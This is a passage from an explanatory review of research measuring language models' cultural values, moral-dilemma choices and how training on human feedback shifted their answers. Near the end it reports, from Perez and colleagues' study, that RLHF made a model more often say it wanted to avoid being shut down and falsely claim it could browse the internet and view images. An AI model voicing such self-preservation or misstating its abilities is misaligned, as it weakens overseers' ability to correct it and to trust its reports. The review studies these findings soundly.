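Both teams also tried persona prompts. Tao and colleagues told the models they were born and living in a particular country, then measured again how far the models' answers were from that country's.

| Model | Average distance, no nationality | Average distance, with nationality | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
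| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The prompt improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries in the three later models and for 80.4% in GPT-3, but GPT-3's improvements were smaller. Its average distance fell by only 0.28 units, compared with 1.04 for GPT-4. GPT-4o's remaining error of 1.57 was still about as large as the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

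The prompt to answer as someone from a particular country worked best for some of the countries that the default answers fitted worst. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 when it answered as an average human being to 2.43 when it answered as a Finn. Its distances from Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra rose by similar amounts.

Exaggeration could explain this. Durmus and colleagues found a clear case of it when they put the question "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" before the survey items for six countries. The model's answers became most similar to those of the country named, including China and Russia. Their detailed example is a question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians called it unacceptable, as did about 31% of Americans. The model gave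 that answer a probability of 0.8% by default, but 73.9% when asked how a Russian would respond. With the Russian prompt, it gave "morally acceptable" a probability of only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose that answer.

The model justified its answer with claims about traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christianity. Russians were divided on the question, but the model gave a stereotyped answer. A nationality prompt can therefore improve a country's average score across many questions and still misrepresent its people on some of them.

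Nationality prompts have similar effects on newer models from other developers. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) tested them on models whose weights anyone can download, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Naming the country again partly corrected the models' Western-leaning default. The study also used software to search for better instructions, then tested those instructions on countries left out of the search. They often brought the models' answers closer to those of people in African-Islamic, South Asian, Latin American and Orthodox European countries, but the answers still matched a minority of countries poorly.

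### Asking in another language

Because a model might learn a culture's values from text in its language, Durmus and colleagues tested whether changing the language of the questions changed whose answers the model's resembled. Their model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations. The model's answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak these languages. When asked in Russian, it still answered more like people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than like Russians.

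Naming a nationality and translating the question could have opposite effects. When asked how someone from Turkey would respond, the model answered that the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests, a view shared by about 57% of Turkish respondents. When asked the same question in Turkish without a country being named, it defended the right to free speech.

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, combined the two methods. They used a 24-question survey by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions, including individualism and power distance (how far people accept inequality of power). Each score uses four questions:

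score = a × (answer 1 − answer 2) + b × (answer 3 − answer 4) + constant

The researchers asked ChatGPT how an average American, Chinese, German, Japanese or Spanish person would answer. They used two English wordings for all five nationalities, and also the local language for all but the American. The table shows the correlation between ChatGPT's six scores and each country's actual scores.

| Country | English, "For an average..." | English, "In the... culture setting" | Local language |
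|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.70 | 0.41 | |
| China | −0.77 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Germany | −0.66 | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Japan | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Spain | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.32 |

The evidence is weaker than Cao and colleagues suggested when they concluded that ChatGPT aligned strongly with American culture and that English prompts shifted its answers for other cultures towards American ones. None of these correlations is statistically significant. Even the 0.70 for the United States has a p-value of 0.12, because each correlation compares only six pairs of numbers. In all four countries, the local language did produce a better match than either English wording, which is consistent with the effect they suggested.

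ChatGPT's scores were also very unstable. Its answers about China produced an individualism score of 52.5 with one English wording and −35 with the other. The formula magnifies small changes in the answers, and ChatGPT gave the same answer under both wordings to only 58% of the questions about China.

In another test, the researchers asked ChatGPT how important interesting work is to an average Chinese person, on a scale from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5. ChatGPT's score was 1.5. It rose to 2.5 after they supplied a correct description of Chinese culture and to 3.5 after they supplied irrelevant text. They wrote that ChatGPT held to its own opinion when given irrelevant text, but in their figures the irrelevant text changed the score more than the correct description did.

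Older multilingual models matched national values poorly even in the local language. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) tested mBERT, XLM and XLM-R in 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country or region. They turned survey questions into sentences with a missing word, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___". The score was the difference between the log probabilities of two opposite words, here "important" and "unimportant".

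The models' scores differed between languages but agreed only weakly with Hofstede's data and the World Values Survey. Learning from text in many languages was not enough for this method to recover their speakers' values, though this doesn't show that the models were Western. The method may be partly responsible for the weak agreement, because the single word a model fills in is a crude measure of a value and the researchers relied mostly on machine translation.

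Newer studies have found that language has a modest effect. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) summarizes a study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu that tested seven models across 64 countries and eight languages. The models matched a country's answers slightly better in that country's own language, but they still agreed most with the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and least with Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh.

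Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral and civic judgements in several languages with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model's answers varied with the language, but the variation did not reproduce the moral differences between countries. The answers again best matched those from Western, rich and democratic countries.

### How precisely can researchers place a model?

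Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map experiment in May and July 2026 with twelve models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project. They asked every question in English and compared the models with 88 countries. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map.

| Model | Developer's location | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular |
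|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
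| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

All ten models, including the four Chinese ones, were on the self-expression side of the map. Nguyen and Ahmad call this a robust replication of the Western lean. They note that the models' average position, (2.97, 0.59), is close to the (3.35, 0.50) they took from Tao and colleagues' study.

But they mainly replicated the position on one axis, self-expression. On the other axis the models ranged from −1.72 to 3.96, a spread that the average hides. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-3B are each more than three units from the average. Even on the self-expression axis, Gemma2-2B scored 0.88, only half a unit from the average country's 0.38. The table is better evidence that the models share a lean towards self-expression than that they share a resemblance to Sweden or Australia.

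The Saudi-Chinese model, AceGPT-7B, which was trained further on Arabic text, has no position because it refused the question on national pride and sometimes others. Nguyen and Ahmad state at one point that the Western lean holds for models aimed at Arabic speakers, but their results can't show this. As an illustration, they filled in a neutral answer for national pride, which put AceGPT at about (0.5, 1.5), near East Asian and Eastern European countries. They did not treat this position as a valid result.

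Llama 3.1 8B also could not be placed on the map, because it refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts. These questions help separate countries, so training a model to avoid controversial topics can make it impossible to place.

The researchers' main interest was in how much the answers vary for reasons unrelated to culture. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

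ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompts) ÷ variation between models

The ratio adds the standard deviation of a model's answers between runs to the standard deviation between prompts, then divides the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. If these are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2 points, the ratio is (0.5 + 1.0) / 1.2 = 1.25. When the ratio is above 1, asking the question once can't reliably distinguish that model from the others.

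In 49 of the 117 cases where it could be calculated (42%), the ratio exceeded 1. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. Answers were least reliable on abortion and most reliable on autonomy. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of 29 reworded prompts differently from the standard one.

The tone of the prompt also affected the answers. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote friendly and combative versions of the standard instructions, and one of these shifted Mistral-7B's answers by 2.41 units, a distance comparable to those between countries. Qwen2.5-3B's answers shifted by no more than 0.11. On average, both tones made the models' answers more secular and more self-expressive. Nguyen and Ahmad also cite 2025 work by Khan and colleagues, who tested five leading models and found that cultural results depended on how the questions were presented.

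The ratio is a good reason not to rank models, but it doesn't test the Western lean. Its denominator is the variation between models, not between countries. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the denominator would be small and the ratio could be high, even if that answer clearly differed from the one people in Jordan gave. The ratio also describes a single administration, whereas Tao and colleagues averaged ten wordings, which reduces the effect of any one of them. But they used only one tone, so their averages could not reveal shifts like Mistral's.

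### Why do the answers look Western?

The most common explanation is the training text. Most of the internet text available to developers comes from people in rich countries, so a model trained to predict it will tend to reproduce their opinions. Atari and colleagues summed up this view as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". The model that Durmus and colleagues tested had learned mainly from English text.

The Chinese models in Nguyen and Ahmad's study do not fit a simple version of this explanation. Their developers trained them heavily on Chinese text, yet their answers were not close to Chinese values on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore think the Western lean comes more from the survey method, which reduces answers to ten English questions to two dimensions, than from the training data. They acknowledge that they did not test other languages or questions.

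Ten questions can't account for the whole effect, because it also appeared when Durmus and colleagues used more than 2,500 questions and no map, and when Atari and colleagues used 262 variables. Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not remove it. Chinese models that can answer an English survey must have learned from some English text, so their results don't rule out the training data as a cause. The instrument seems to have a large effect on a model's exact position and a smaller one on the general direction.

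The people who rate answers during post-training may also influence whose culture a model's answers resemble. Tao and colleagues suggested that human feedback may have made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular than GPT-3. But GPT-3, which they describe as a model without RLHF, already leaned towards self-expression. Most of the feedback for Anthropic's model came from North Americans, but when Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF, they found no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This counts against the raters as the main cause, at least in that model.

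Other parts of post-training could still matter. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of translation by Chinese and American models, cites a cross-cultural evaluation in which models grouped more by how developers had aligned them than by the developers' nationality. If companies in different countries train their assistants to be similarly tolerant and cautious, the models' survey answers may converge even when the original training text differs.

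No study has separated these causes by training otherwise identical models on different text and with different raters, then testing them in several languages. The existing evidence best fits a combination of causes. The training text is the most likely source of the general lean, and the survey method probably accounts for much of the variation between models.

### Does further training help?

Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can move a model's answers closer to those of other cultures. *CulturePark* (2024) reports that versions of GPT-3.5-turbo fine-tuned on cultural data came much closer to Hofstede's country scores than the original model or GPT-4. But the prompt told the models that they were a "culture chatbot", so the test measured their knowledge of cultures more than their default opinions. The researchers also chose the constants in Hofstede's formula to fit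 his data, so the distances depend partly on that choice.

Czolgowski and Iyasele examined what happens to groups that the training leaves out. They tested Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on a single question about how important God is in a person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model answered as 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. The average answer in their survey data was 2.8 in China, 6.7 in the United States and 6.4 in Slovakia, which stood in for Poland.

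They measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, scaled from 0 to 1. No model fitted its home country best. The Chinese-built Qwen had the worst result of all for Chinese people, at 0.436. It was also the smallest of the three models. Liu and colleagues had found that larger Qwen models match survey answers better, so Qwen's size may partly explain its poor result.

Matching Americans was hard too. On a question about religion, 37% of American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education gave the highest possible answer. When Bielik played such a man, it chose 5, a more moderate answer, about 90% of the time. A model can be too moderate on religion to represent Americans, even if its answers on other subjects look American.

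The researchers then trained Bielik on the answers that its five worst-represented groups had given to other survey questions. This took fewer than 1,200 examples and less than 15 minutes. The mismatch fell by 16.8%, and Bielik represented all five groups better. But some of the errors shifted to other groups, and groups of elderly Chinese people replaced the American groups as the worst represented.

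## How did models answer moral dilemmas?

Most 2023 models gave the obvious answer when a moral question had one. On harder questions, most showed no firm preference, but a few commercial models did, and their preferences often matched. Later work shows that such answers can depend on how researchers label the options and how neatly they describe the situation.

Obvious moral questions and true dilemmas test different things. Almost everyone agrees that a driver should stop for a pedestrian, so a model that chooses to drive on has made a mistake, and researchers can count such mistakes. People don't agree on whether to help a dying parent end her life, so researchers can't mark a model's choice right or wrong, but the choice may show a preference that they can compare with the choices of people or other models.

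Even a perfect score on obvious moral questions doesn't show that a model can reason about morality. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue by analogy that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would also repeat their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

### The MoralChoice survey

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave language models a survey called MoralChoice. Each scenario describes a situation in a sentence or two and offers two actions. In 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, while in 680 high-ambiguity ones, neither is. The researchers based the scenarios on ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", "do not deceive" and "do your duty".

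GPT-4 drafted 1,142 low-ambiguity scenarios. The researchers removed duplicates, had three annotators judge each scenario that remained, and dropped those that a majority found ambiguous. For the high-ambiguity set, they wrote 100 scenarios by hand, gave them to text-davinci-003 as examples for generating more, and reviewed its output themselves.

They gave the survey to 28 models from seven developers, mostly in May and June 2023. The models ranged from one of Google's with 80 million parameters to GPT-4, and all had some post-training. Each model saw every scenario in three formats:

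- choose A or B
- repeat the preferred action word for word
- answer yes or no to whether it prefers one action over the other

The researchers presented the actions in both orders in each of the three formats, which made six question forms. They sampled five answers per form for the clear scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones, at temperature 1. They calculated the probability of an action as the share of valid answers in which the model chose it, averaged over the six forms.

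They measured uncertainty with entropy. If a model chooses action 1 with probability p, then:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 bits if the model always makes the same choice and 1 bit if it chooses each action half the time. The averaged probability can have high entropy for two different reasons, as in these two invented models. The example uses three question forms instead of six for brevity.

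| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of action 1 under each form | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |
| Average probability | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.95 bits | 0.95 bits |
| Average entropy within each form | 0.47 bits | 0.95 bits |
| Consistency | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Both models look undecided on average. Model Y really is undecided, because it wavers however the researcher puts the question. Model X is fairly sure of its answer each time, but the third wording reverses it. Scherrer and colleagues separate the two cases with a consistency score. When all the forms count equally, it comes to:

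consistency = 1 − (entropy of the average − average entropy within each form)

Model X's score is 1 − (0.95 − 0.47) = 0.52. The researchers treated a model as certain if its average entropy within each form was below 0.7 bits, which is roughly the entropy of an 80–20 split, and as consistent if its score was at least 0.6. Model X would count as certain but inconsistent.

Some features of the method can make a model look more or less undecided than it is. If a model gave no valid answer to a scenario under one form, the researchers recorded a probability of 0.5, the same as for an even split. In the yes-or-no format, a model that always answers "no" rejects action 1 in one order and action 2 in the other, so it also averages 0.5. Small samples can make a model look less undecided. If a model chose at random, its measured entropy would average about 0.83 bits with five answers per form and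 0.92 with ten, instead of the full 1 bit.

### Clear answers and shared preferences

In the low-ambiguity scenarios, most models gave a high probability to the common-sense action. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.1 chose it consistently. GPT-4 had drafted these scenarios under instructions to make one action obviously better, so its result is weaker evidence than Claude's.

Six models were clearly less certain on these scenarios. All six had fewer than 7 billion parameters, but several other models of that size did better. Scherrer and colleagues found that the three from OpenAI resembled Model X, giving confident answers that changed with the format or the order of the actions. The three from Google and the BigScience project were consistent but unsure.

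Most of the remaining errors involved deception or cheating, often in sport or games. In one scenario a basketball player can fake a foul to win a free throw, and in another a marathon runner can take a shortcut unseen. At least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred the dishonest action in both, giving it a probability of 75% or more. Such errors were rare overall. No model that was both certain and consistent strongly preferred the worse action in more than 7 of the 244 scenarios involving deception, or 6 of the 74 involving cheating.

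Most models were uncertain on the high-ambiguity scenarios, as the researchers had expected. Seven were not, and split their answers about 80–20 on average. These were text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, two Claude models, and Google's PaLM 2 and largest Flan-T5 model in the study.

Four of the seven, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the two Claude models, also agreed with one another. Across the ambiguous scenarios, every pair of the four had a correlation of at least 0.75 between their choices. None of the four had a correlation above 0.28 with any model in a second group, which included open models and two models from AI21 Labs. All four refused to help a terminally ill mother die and chose to continue a revolution against an oppressive regime although it would cost lives. In the role of a doctor in a refugee camp, all four chose to take medicine from a pharmacy against the authorities' orders.

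Scherrer and colleagues suspected that the companies' training on human preferences had produced these shared choices. The comparison can't confirm this, because the commercial models also differed from the open ones in size and training data.

It is also unclear how ambiguous some of the scenarios were. Annotators judged whether one action was clearly better in the low-ambiguity set, but the researchers relied on their own judgement for the high-ambiguity set, and they collected no human choices. In one high-ambiguity scenario, someone on a date learns that the other person has booked them a surprise holiday, and must either admit that there is no connection or accept the trip and pretend. All four models chose honesty, and most people might too. The models' agreement on a case like this could reflect common sense rather than a preference specific to commercial models.

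*Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) did collect human answers, but only from 30 Chinese university students. It tested four models on 472 scenarios in Chinese. GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro made choices close to the students', while the Chinese models Ernie and ChatGLM were less decided. GPT-3.5 had written the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage, as with GPT-4 in MoralChoice.

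### Whom should a self-driving car spare?

The Moral Machine experiment provides a much larger set of human decisions for comparison, 40 million in all. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned its pictures into text and gave 50,000 randomly generated scenarios to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the smallest Llama 2 chat model. GPT-4 answered only 10,000 because of the cost. For each scenario, Takemoto asked which of two outcomes, "Case 1" or "Case 2", was better.

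Both GPT models gave valid answers about 95% of the time, PaLM 2 nearly 100% and Llama 2 80%. Takemoto also tried a larger Llama 2 model but left it out because it almost never made a choice.

The scenarios varied nine factors at once, including age, gender and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. To isolate one factor, Takemoto measured how much it changed the chance of being spared, averaged over the other factors. For example, if a model spared women 60% of the time and men 45% of the time, the effect of being female would be 0.15.

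| Model | Three strongest preferences | Differences from human answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | More people, humans over pets, women over men | Slightly favoured less fit people |
| GPT-4 | Humans over pets, more people, law-abiding people | Slightly favoured less fit people |
| PaLM 2 | Pedestrians over passengers, humans over pets, women over men | Slightly favoured smaller groups, less fit people and people of lower status |
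| Llama 2 | More people, people of higher status, passengers over pedestrians | Nearly neutral between humans and pets, slightly favoured men and lawbreakers |

People in the original experiment mainly favoured humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Overall, the two GPT models' preferences were closest to theirs, and PaLM 2's were farthest.

PaLM 2 may have tended to save fewer people because it misread the dilemmas. When asked why it had chosen the smaller group, it often answered that this would "result in the death of fewer people". It gave the same reason when the two groups were equal in size. The explanation may not describe how PaLM 2 reached its choice, but it doesn't suggest a preference for more deaths.

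Many of the models' preferences were stronger than the human ones. GPT-4, for instance, favoured humans, larger groups and law-abiding people more strongly than human respondents did. Takemoto suggested that language models may make more uncompromising decisions than people. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the human figures average the answers of many people who disagree. If half of them always spared women and the other half always spared men, the average effect of gender would be zero, even though each person was uncompromising. A fairer test would compare each model with individual people.

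The labels on the options may also matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld". Their result casts most doubt on the small preferences in the table and on any ranking of the models by how human their answers are.

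If a model tends to choose one label regardless of the scenario, this would weaken a measured preference on a factor such as gender but not create one, provided that men and women appear equally often under each label. The tendency is a more serious problem for the choice between swerving and staying on course. In Takemoto's example, staying on course is Case 1. If that order was the same throughout, a habit of choosing the first option would look like a preference for inaction.

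Among more recent models, the larger ones tend to be closer to the human averages. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, used the same method on 75 versions of models, 95% of them released in 2024 or 2025. He treated the nine effects as coordinates and measured each model's distance D from the human average. The distance fell as the model's size S increased:

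D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large was therefore about 21% closer to people, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained half of the variation between models. After Takemoto accounted for size, release date made no difference, but models that reason at length before answering were closer to people. This advantage was greatest among smaller models.

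A model with a shorter distance isn't necessarily more ethical. The human averages include a preference for saving athletes over obese people and high-status people over low-status people, so a model that treated these people equally would score worse on both factors. The measure also penalises strong preferences heavily. A model with the same preferences as humans, but each twice as strong, would be exactly as far from the human average as a model that chose at random. Takemoto reused the earlier prompts, so Oh and Demberg's objection to the labels applies here too.

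### ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem

People also ask chatbots for moral advice, and the answers can affect their own judgement. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked on 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, wording the question several ways and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

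The researchers don't report how often the model took each side. They also changed the wording between conversations, so their test can't show whether the wording or random sampling reversed the advice. MoralChoice can separate these two causes because it uses six forms of each question and samples the answers to each form repeatedly.

A week later, the researchers showed the advice to people in the United States. Each participant read one of six answers from ChatGPT, three for sacrificing one person to save five and three against, and then judged one version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger in front of it. Most people normally accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the stranger.

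Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a "moral advisor". In both versions of the problem, participants who read an argument for the sacrifice found it more acceptable than those who read an argument against it. In the bridge version, advice attributed to the "moral advisor" reversed the majority view. Naming ChatGPT as the source made no statistically significant difference to the advice's effect.

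The participants seemed largely unaware of this influence. About 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but the judgements of this group still differed according to the advice they had read. Only 67% thought that other participants would have judged the same way without it.

The effect may be smaller among ordinary readers. The analysis includes only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who later correctly identified both what the advice was and who had given it. Krügel and colleagues planned this exclusion in advance, but it leaves out the people who paid the least attention and were probably influenced least. Because every participant read some advice, the experiment shows the difference between the effects of the two kinds of advice, but not how far either moved people from the judgement they would have made alone.

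In a follow-up, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) ran two studies with 1,925 people in total and found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did. It also affected some decisions that had nothing to do with morality. But it didn't sway every decision, and those based on negative emotions were especially resistant.

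### Moral foundations and a conservative profile

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 questions, which cover moral principles rather than particular cases. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave it to Google's PaLM and four versions of GPT-3, asking each question 50 times and using the most common answer. They then compared each model with liberals, moderates and conservatives in three human samples by adding up the differences between their scores on the five moral foundations.

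PaLM and three of the GPT-3 versions were closest to conservatives. The version called DaVinci2, for example, was 1.23 points from the conservatives in a sample of anonymous internet users and 4.03 from the liberals. The exception was DaVinci3, the newest version, which was closest to Korean moderates, at 1.82, and almost as close to Korean liberals, at 1.83.

DaVinci2's conservative-looking scores seem to conflict with the left-leaning results that GPT-3.5 models produced on political tests. One explanation is that liberals mostly stress care and fairness, while conservatives give all five moral foundations similar weight, so a model that rates every question similarly, whatever its content, will look conservative. DaVinci2's scores were fairly even across the foundations. When it was told to answer as a conservative, its scores moved away from those of real conservatives because it gave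 fairness much less weight than they do.

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested whether moral prompts changed how much DaVinci2 offered when asked for a charitable donation. It offered an average of $145 with the prompt "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", $88 with "You do not like to cause harm", and $93 with no moral prompt. They saw this as evidence that questionnaire scores are linked to behaviour. But a prompt about self-sacrifice could encourage generosity directly, so the result doesn't show that a model's usual scores predict what it will do.

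Later studies found gaps between models' general principles and their judgements of particular cases. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Nunes and colleagues, who called this "moral hypocrisy". Liu and colleagues measured something similar by asking models whether a kind of behaviour, such as loud shouting, was moral, and then having them choose between two actions in a situation involving it. The two answers matched 77% of the time for GPT-3.5, 68% for Gemini, 52% for ChatGLM and 42% for Ernie. Some mismatches may be reasonable, since the situation can change whether an action is wrong.

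### Do ready-made scenarios flatter the models?

The scenarios in most of these tests are short and tidy. In MoralChoice's low-ambiguity set, situations average about 15 words, and the bad option may be as blunt as "I accelerate and hit the pedestrian". Kilov and colleagues argue that whoever writes such a scenario has already done much of the moral reasoning by leaving out irrelevant details, using loaded words such as "steal" or "lie", and presenting the situation as a choice that needs a moral judgement. Outside a test, a person or model first has to notice which details are morally relevant.

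To find out how much this helps, they ran two experiments with six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models and a group of ordinary people each answered five questions about a scenario:

- which of its features matter morally
- how important each feature is
- why it matters
- what the overall judgement should be
- what further information would help

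Nearly 600 other people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers and said which was better on each point.

The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research. No model's answers were significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five questions, and each model's were better on at least one. Four models were better than the humans at identifying the morally relevant features. GPT-4o had the largest lead, enough that the judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

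For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o rewrite them to remove morally loaded language and surround the important details with irrelevant ones. DeepSeek's chat model, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet now did significantly worse than people at identifying which features mattered. The judges would prefer Claude's answer to the human one only about 41% of the time. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people. No model differed significantly from people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching an overall judgement.

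The human standard was high in both experiments because the researchers chose the best of several human answers for each scenario but used each model's first response. They also selected the moral philosophers' answers in the second experiment, but the philosophers did no better than the ordinary people.

The reversal supports the claim that ready-made scenarios make some models look better than they are, but it doesn't show why. The second set of scenarios was new as well as less tidy, whereas the models may have seen the published ones in training. The experiments also compared the models with different human answers, so if the second group of people wrote better ones, every model would appear to do worse. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it had rewritten the scenarios. Giving the same models and people a tidy and a messy version of each new scenario would separate these explanations.

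## What did training on human feedback change in the answers?

Training on human feedback made language models describe themselves as more pleasant and usually made their political answers somewhat more liberal. In at least one widely used model, the answers also became less varied. Most of this evidence comes from two early studies. One tested a single company's models at successive points in training, and the other compared the answers of nine models from two companies with American opinion polls.

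### One training run at Anthropic

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2023, first released in December 2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues compared Anthropic's base models with versions that had gone through 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 steps of RLHF in the same training run. The models came in seven sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Versions of the same size had learned from the same original text, so differences between them should come from the RLHF.

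The researchers had a language model write the items instead of using questionnaires designed for people. They produced 154 test sets, 133 of which were made up of statements for a model to accept or reject. Of those 133, 6 covered politics, 8 religion, 17 ethics and 26 personality. Most of the others covered wishes or behaviour that could be dangerous in a more capable AI system, such as seeking power.

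They built and used each set in four steps:

1. They asked an assistant for statements that a certain kind of person, such as a Buddhist, would agree with and other people would not.
2. They made the opposite request to get statements that such a person would reject.
3. A preference model, the model that predicts raters' choices during RLHF, estimated whether each statement had the right label. The researchers kept up to 500 statements of each kind.
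4. They asked the model under test whether each statement was something it would say, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

For example, the set on openness includes "I dislike reading fictional stories", so "No" counts as the open answer. In each set, "Yes" was the matching answer for half the statements and "No" for the other half. Like reverse-keying, this balance kept a habit of agreeing from looking like a strong opinion.

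Paid workers rated a sample of the statements 4.4 out of 5 for relevance on average, and a majority agreed with the label in 95.5% of cases. They also noticed that most statements expressed a strong version of the view. A model's scores therefore show how it responds to clear-cut claims, and are less informative about subtle differences of opinion.

### How the stated views changed

RLHF shifted the 52-billion-parameter model's political answers both left and right. The model became more supportive of immigration, as American liberals tend to be, and of gun rights, as conservatives tend to be. On general political statements, its answers after RLHF were more liberal than conservative. Santurkar and colleagues later mistakenly cited the gun-rights result as an example of a view associated with the left.

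Both positions are permissive, so they could fit the libertarian lean that political tests later found in chatbots. But six sets of political statements are too few to establish that lean, and Perez and colleagues did not test for it.

On religion, the model came to agree more with Eastern traditions such as Buddhism than with Judaism or Islam. On ethics, it moved strongly away from moral nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong. It agreed more with statements from three rival theories:

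- virtue ethics, which stresses good character and showed the clearest increase
- deontology, which stresses duties
- utilitarianism, which stresses well-being

After training on human feedback, the model's utilitarian answers favoured following generally beneficial rules over judging each act by its results. Its answers also became less likely to justify harmful means by good ends.

Agreement with all three theories suggests that RLHF did not give the model a single moral theory. The researchers wrote a separate set of statements for each theory, and a person could accept many statements from every set. The model may simply have become more likely to agree with statements that sound morally serious.

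The personality results resemble the flattering profile that many 2023 chatbots showed on questionnaires. RLHF greatly increased the model's agreement with agreeable, conscientious and open statements and its disagreement with manipulative, psychopathic and narcissistic ones. The model also gave more answers showing deference to experts, intellectual interests and caution about risk. Because the comparison starts from the same base model, it is good evidence that human feedback can produce much of this profile.

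After RLHF, the model also strongly agreed with statements that it was conscious and deserved moral consideration, and it more often said it wanted to avoid being shut down. It falsely claimed that it could use the internet and view images. RLHF had made it more confident about itself even where its claims were false, so its claims about consciousness are weak evidence that it was conscious. Perez and colleagues warned against taking such statements at face value.

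RLHF also changed how the model completed sentences with a missing pronoun. The test used roughly 3,000 sentences about people in different jobs, such as a dentist explaining a procedure to a patient. With more RLHF, the model's choice between "he" and "she" depended less on the actual share of women in each job, and the model became more likely to use "they".

These models were trained only to be helpful. Raters chose the more helpful of two replies, and the RLHF run did not include separate training to avoid harmful ones. Such training could change answers about guns, power or a wish to survive, so the results may not apply to assistants trained in both ways.

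### What the preference models add

A preference model that scores "Yes" above "No" on statements supporting gun rights could have taught the assistant to support them. To check for this, Perez and colleagues gave their preference models the same questions and compared the answers each one favored with those of the assistant it had helped to train.

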